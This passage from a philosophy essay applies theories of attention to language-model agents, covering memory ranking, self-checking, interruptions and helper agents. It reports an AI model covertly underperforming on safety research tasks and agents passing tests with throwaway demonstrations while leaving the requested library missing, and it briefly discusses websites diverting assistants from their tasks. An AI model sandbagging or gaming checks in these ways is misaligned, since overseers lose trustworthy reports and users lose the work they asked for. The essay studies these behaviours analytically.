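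Thinking about something else does not always interfere with a task so much. *Internal state control is a general property of LLMs* reports that Qwen and Gemma models were very likely to copy everything but the last token correctly under either instruction. At the last token, models thinking about a word often tried to keep writing. Kowalski and colleagues gave Gemma 3 27B algebra problems on which its accuracy ranged from 96 to 11 percent, and thinking about an unrelated word made no measurable difference to its accuracy at any level of difficulty. Dehaene and Naccache, however, mention a moderate drop in performance when Claude held an idea in mind during arithmetic.

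Kowalski and colleagues suggest that the extra thought may interfere little with the copying because it uses spare capacity. It was strongest at punctuation and at words like "the", where copying demands little. Using spare capacity would not by itself preserve unison, just as it did not for the proofreader whose idle inner voice took up a song. The thought of aquariums is compatible with unison only if the capacity it uses could not have served the copying, and the experiments have not shown that.

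All this assumes that the task is only copying. But an instruction to write a sentence *while thinking about aquariums* arguably sets a single task with two parts. The thought then serves the task, and the model can have full unison with exactly the same internal activity. If the instruction were not to think about aquariums, the same thought would break unison. Mole can accept both conclusions because, as with the flautist, the same activity can be part of a unison in one setting and not in another.

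Unison is harder to achieve if the instructions count as two tasks. Whatever selects the next word could serve the copying, but when it puts "dust" into the sentence about the vase, it serves only the instruction to think about dust, so the copying lacks full attention. On Henry's version of the theory, which treats distraction as defective attention, the model might still be attending to the copying, but badly.

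The single-task reading also has a problem, because a model could copy the sentence perfectly without representing aquariums at all. It would meet Mole's negative condition, since none of its resources would be used for anything irrelevant, but it would have ignored half of its instructions. Mole would have to say that the model was not performing the combined task. Researchers would need to look inside the model to establish that, since the text it wrote would be the same either way.

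## Language-model agents on long tasks

An agent that works on a program for an hour, unlike a model copying a sentence, has many reasons to change its priorities, because tests fail, files contain surprises and users change their minds. It also has a written goal and often a list of steps, so there is more for both theories to describe than in a single reply.

### One repair job

Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, runs Claude models in a loop with tools. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* describes the loop as gathering context, acting and verifying the results. Whatever the model is to use has to fit in its context window, the stretch of text it can take in at once. Anthropic's *Explore the context window* illustrates a job in a window of 200,000 tokens:

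1. Before the user types anything, the software loads 7,850 tokens. These include general instructions, the project's conventions and notes that the agent wrote in earlier sessions.
2. The user asks, in 45 tokens, for a repair to a login fault.
3. The agent reads four files and runs a search. When it opens a test file, the software adds a rule that applies only to test files.
4. The agent explains the fault, edits the program, adds a test and runs all the tests.
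5. The user asks for a second repair and wants a helper, called a subagent, to do the research. The helper is another run of Claude with its own window. It reads 6,100 tokens of files and sends back a result of 420 tokens.
6. The user tells the software to compact the conversation, which replaces it with a summary about 12 percent as long. The software also does this by itself when the window is nearly full.

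The summary keeps the user's requests, important pieces of code and a note of unfinished work, but the agent no longer has the exact code it read. The software reloads the project's general instructions from disk, but it doesn't reload the rule about test files until the agent next opens a test file. Anthropic warns that detailed instructions from early in a conversation can get lost.

On a longer job, the agent may keep a task list that marks each item as pending, in progress or completed. Ordinary software determines much of what is in the model's context, often by fixed rules, and the model determines the rest by what it reads and writes.

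### Ranking stored memories

An agent that runs for weeks may collect more notes than its window can hold. *Generative Agents* (2023) describes an early way to choose among them. A language model ran 25 characters in a simulated village, each with a long record of what it had seen and done. Whenever a character had to act, the software scored each memory in three ways:

- *Recency* fell by 0.5 percent for every hour of game time since the character last used the memory.
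- *Importance* was a rating from 1 to 10 that the language model gave each new memory. Tidying a room got a 2, and asking someone on a date got an 8.
- *Relevance* was the cosine similarity between two lists of numbers, one representing the memory and the other the current situation.

The software rescaled each score to lie between 0 and 1 and combined them:

score = *a* × recency + *b* × importance + *c* × relevance

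The researchers set all three weights, *a*, *b* and *c*, to 1. Suppose a café owner in the village is planning a party and wonders who could help. One memory is of a friend's offer to decorate, and another is of wiping the counter a moment ago.

| Memory | Recency | Importance | Relevance | Score with equal weights | Score with recency weighted 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Friend's offer | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 2.0 | 2.6 |
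| Wiping the counter | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 1.4 | 3.2 |

With equal weights, the friend's offer ranks first. Tripling the weight of recency reverses the order. The software then adds the highest-ranked memories to the model's input, as many as will fit. The researchers explain that scoring recency helps keep recent events in the character's "attentional sphere".

Most retrieval-based memory systems still use this scheme, according to *Beyond Memory Leaderboards* (Sheverev, Finkelstein and Nikolenko, 2026). *Learning What to Remember* (2026) objects that people set the weights by hand and that the score affects only what an agent retrieves, not what it forgets. It instead proposes a single value that the system learns.

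Other designs give the agent more control over its notes. In MemGPT, also from 2023, the model uses tools to move text between its context window and outside storage. Sheverev and colleagues also describe A-MEM, which rewrites the descriptions of old notes when a related new one arrives, and Memory-R1, which uses whether its later answers are right to learn when to add, update or delete a note. *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026) describes a similar system, AgeMem, in which storing, retrieving and discarding notes are actions that the agent learns through training. The agent learned to summarise its results before its window filled up.

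### Is a ranked note a mental state?

On Watzl's theory, attention orders only a subject's current mental states, not standing ones such as everything a person knows about France while thinking about something else. An agent's stored notes are more like that standing knowledge, so ranking them is at most a way of choosing what the agent will have in mind next. Similarly, an assistant who sorts a manager's letters does not thereby order the manager's attention, since the manager may ignore the letter on top.

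Agents often ignore the notes they receive. Xu, Li and Xu (2026), in *Delivered, Not Used*, examined 8,000 runs in which agents repaired programs using one of three memory systems. A language model read each run's record and judged whether each note was relevant and whether the agent had acted on it. Most notes were irrelevant, and agents left between 51 and 80 percent of the relevant ones unused, depending on the memory system. In two of the systems, most deliveries repeated something already in view, so an unused note does not always mean that the agent overlooked the information. Still, the results show that a memory system's ranking is a poor guide to what influences the agent.

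Once a note is in the context window, the model may represent the note's content, and such representations are better candidates for mental states than a text file is. The retrieval score helps determine which of these representations the model will form, but it does not rank them.

AgeMem comes closer than the village characters to meeting Watzl's requirement that the subject regulate the order, because the agent's own actions change what is in its context. But managing notes seems to be preparation that influences attention without being attention itself, like clearing a desk in order to concentrate.

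### Checking work without being told

In *LLMs lack latent attention?*, Dan Hicks (2026) described three weeks of using Claude Code. Claude was very good at finding errors, anticipating bugs and writing tests when told to. Otherwise, it would declare faulty code finished without checking it, even when its own plan ended with a list of checks.

Hicks's explanation draws on a talk by the philosopher Jelle Bruineberg. People have many interests, most of which don't matter at any given moment, but a small change can make one matter. A parent may not think about their child all morning, yet react at once when the school's number appears on their phone. As Hicks understood the talk, *latent attention* monitors interests that are not currently relevant and activates them when they become important. Hicks suggests that Claude handles whatever its context mentions but lacks this kind of monitoring,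 so the goal of writing reliable code does not lead it to test the code.

This is one user's observation of one product in the spring of 2026, and it does not fit well with a larger study. In *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?*, Luo, Wei and colleagues (2026) ran ten models three times each on 89 command-line tasks, using software whose basic instructions did not mention checking. Language models identified when each agent first had a complete solution, and the researchers tested that version. The agents then checked their solutions in 99.53 percent of runs, but they caught only 61.43 percent of the wrong ones and repaired only 49.36 percent of those they caught. Claude Opus 4.8 always checked, and caught about 58 percent of its wrong solutions.

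So language models, including Claude models, do not generally fail to check their work. The difference may lie partly in the tasks. Hicks was building a chatroom, which has no obvious moment of success, whereas a command-line task often ends with a program that either runs or doesn't.

The software around a model may also affect how much it checks its work. *PhysCodeGym* (2026) reports that the instructions for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, encourage testing, while the researchers saw no equally broad instruction in two versions of Claude Code. Such instructions can't be the whole explanation, since the agents in the larger study checked without them. Models also differ in how much they check, though Claude doesn't always check less. On one task in *Interpreting Coding Agents Through Their Behavioral Trajectories* (2026), Claude Opus 5 ran tests 9.2 times on average and GPT-5.6 Sol 3.6 times.

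*Building to the Test* (2026) reports a result closer to what Hicks saw. Agents asked to build a software library built too little of it when they had no tests to run. When they had tests, they passed them with a throwaway demonstration and left the library unused or missing. The available checks apparently guided the work more than the user's request did.

None of these studies tests latent attention directly. An agent that runs tests at the end of every job may have learned a routine, which requires no monitoring. A better test would involve an interest that seldom matters. For instance, an agent adjusting the layout of a web page might come across a file of customers' unencrypted passwords. If it told the user without being asked, that would be some evidence that it had been monitoring more than the layout.

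On Watzl's theory, an agent without latent attention could still attend, because interests that aren't currently active aren't part of the priority order. But its standing goals would have too little influence on that order, and it would lack much of the flexibility that attention is supposed to provide.

Mole's theory is even more lenient, because an unused ability to run tests is an idle resource, and idle resources do not break unison. Claude could therefore have written the faulty code with full attention. If Claude's own plan included checks, Mole could add that it left part of its task undone, which is a different failing from doing a task inattentively.

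### News in the middle of a job

The village characters from 2023 reacted to some emergencies. If a user changed the state of the stove to "burning" while a character was making breakfast, the character would turn off the stove and start breakfast again. Although this looks like what latent attention would do for someone with an interest in preventing a house fire, the model only had to respond sensibly to a sentence about a burning stove, because the software kept supplying it with descriptions of the character's surroundings.

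Claude Code also depends on its software for updates. If a user types a correction while a tool is running, the agent reads it when the tool finishes, unless the user stops the tool first. The software also adds a note when a file that the agent has read changes on disk. The agent does not choose whether to read the correction or the note.

*When Users Change Their Mind* (2026) introduces InterruptBench, a test in which users interrupt agents during long tasks on the web, and describes earlier research on such interruptions as sparse. The users tell the agent what has changed, so the test measures whether an agent can change course more than whether it would notice the need by itself. To study noticing, researchers could put the urgent news only in an ordinary search result.

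### A job made of smaller tasks

Mole's questions apply well to an agent doing a coding job. The agent works from a written goal and a list of smaller tasks that contribute to it. This fits Mole's amended definition, which allows larger tasks made up of smaller ones. The agent also changes its plan when a test fails, which is some evidence that it understands the job. If it has cognitive resources in Mole's sense, one can ask whether it is using any of them for something else.

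Chang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Switch-SWE*, studied agents with several unfinished tasks. They gave seven coding agents 200 programming tasks, each in two versions: one where the requests for the task came one after another, and one where requests from four other unfinished tasks came in between. Each task had its own copy of the files, but all the requests were part of one conversation. The interruptions lowered the success rate by 11.5 percentage points on average, and by between 6 and 15 points for individual agents.

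The researchers then added a program that showed the agent only the history relevant to its current task, along with short notes on its progress. They tried this with two models:

| Model | Interrupted, without the program | Interrupted, with the program | Uninterrupted, with the program |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 31.5% | 47.0% | 46.0% |
| GLM-5.3 | 43.0% | 48.5% | 49.5% |

A natural explanation on Mole's theory is that material from the other tasks was occupying something the current task needed, until the program removed that material. But the length of the interrupted sessions alone may also have done some of the harm, since they had at least 4.5 times as many tokens to process. Some agents also lost track of what they were supposed to do. One had to submit a single repair but planned to collect the changes from all the tasks. An agent that misunderstands its task may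 still be giving its full attention to what it thinks the task is.

The interruptions also did less harm when they were more closely related to the main task. The average loss was 8.1 points when the other tasks changed files in the same folders, and 14.9 points when they didn't. If tasks interfered mainly by competing for the same resources, we might expect the opposite. Chang and colleagues suggest the agent may be able to reuse what it learns from nearby work. This would fit Mole's rule for divided attention, because the shared knowledge would serve both tasks. But the two groups contained different main tasks, so the comparison is only suggestive.

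### Helpers and copies

Mole's theory also requires a way to decide which resources are the agent's own. Suppose the helper in the repair job works on a file unrelated to the fault. If the helper is one of the main agent's resources, the main agent is no longer giving the repair its full attention, although it cannot know this.

It seems better to treat the helper as a separate agent. Mole requires a cognitive resource to bear directly on the agent's own mental states, as the proofreader's inner voice does. The main agent receives only the helper's result, not the 6,100 tokens the helper reads. The helper's inattention would therefore not count as the main agent's, just as someone who sends a colleague to the library is not inattentive because the colleague daydreams there.

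Anthropic's *Orchestrate teams of Claude Code sessions* describes a closer, still experimental form of cooperation. Several instances of Claude work in separate windows, take items from a shared task list and message one another. Mole allows that a group can attend, so the team might count as an agent with a task of its own. Its background set would then include everything its members can contribute. A member busy with an unnecessary feature would break the team's unison, even if all the others were working well, but an idle member would not.

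When Mole's theory is applied to a language model, the resources should be the computation in a particular run, not the parameters that many runs share. Anthropic's computers may be running the same Claude model for many users at once. If the parameters counted as a resource, they would nearly always be occupied with other users' tasks, and a Claude agent would almost never have unison. That can't be right, because those tasks take nothing away from the agent's own. Mole's idea of an occupied resource makes most sense for something that can't do two things at once, like an inner voice or a pair of eyes.

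### Withheld effort

In *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (November 2026), OpenAI reported that its GPT-6 Astra model did weaker work on some safety research without saying so.

Mole's theory allows for idle resources, so someone can hold back and still be attentive. A chess player who wants to let a child win may have to study the board closely to lose convincingly. The player could also be attentive on Watzl's theory, since seeing the board could have top priority in the player's mind throughout the game.

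The verdict changes if an agent works to make a poor result look like an honest effort. That work doesn't serve the assigned task, so if it uses resources that could have helped, the agent isn't giving the task its full attention. It may instead be giving its full attention to a different task, seeming to try. A low score isn't enough to tell which of these happened, or whether the agent tried hard but lacked the skill.

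### One priority system or several?

Watzl defines a priority system by the priority relations that connect its states. He has not discussed helper agents in these terms, but his definition fairly clearly implies that the main agent and the helper in the repair job have separate priority orders, if they have any at all. The main agent never has the helper's files in its context, so it cannot rank the helper's reading of them above or below anything. When the result arrives, the main agent can give it more or less weight, but it is then ranking its own representation of the helper's report.

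Claude Code can also start a helper with a copy of the main agent's conversation. At first both have the same text in context, so their orders might match exactly. They would still be two separate orders, because what one agent reads next doesn't change the other's order.

A team with a shared task list is a less clear case. The list puts some items ahead of others, since no member can start an item until the items it depends on are complete. But it orders tasks rather than anyone's mental states. The members do communicate, and Watzl doubts that sight and hearing have separate systems because they communicate too. But communication alone can't be enough to make a single system, or two people who email each other would share one.

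A team would more plausibly count as a single attention system if an urgent discovery by one member immediately interrupted what the others were doing. Messages allow something similar, but each recipient still has to read the message and decide how to respond. Watzl holds that a unified subject and a unified attention system go together, so a team most plausibly contains several subjects or none.

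### Competing for the attention of assistants

As people hand more of their online tasks to assistants, businesses will have reason to influence what the assistants select. In *Attention is all they need*, González de la Torre, Pérez-Verdugo and Barandiaran (2024) predict a battle to capture digital assistants, like the present one to capture people. They expect that people may need "attention guards" to protect them on the web, similar to the ad blockers in some browsers. They argue that search engines, which also direct people's attention, already give worse results because marketers spend so much on ranking highly.

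That precedent also shows that the prediction could come true even if assistants never attend to anything, since marketers influence search engines and nobody supposes that a search engine has a mind. Whether an assistant's attention has been captured depends on what happens inside it. Suppose a user asks an assistant to book a flight, and a travel site gets it to compare hotels instead. On Mole's theory, the site has drawn the assistant into another task, provided that the assistant has tasks. On Watzl's, the site has captured the assistant's attention only if the assistant perceives the hotels as salient and gives them priority for that reason. A site that only gets its page to the top of the assistant's search results has influenced a ranking program, and the assistant may still ignore the page.
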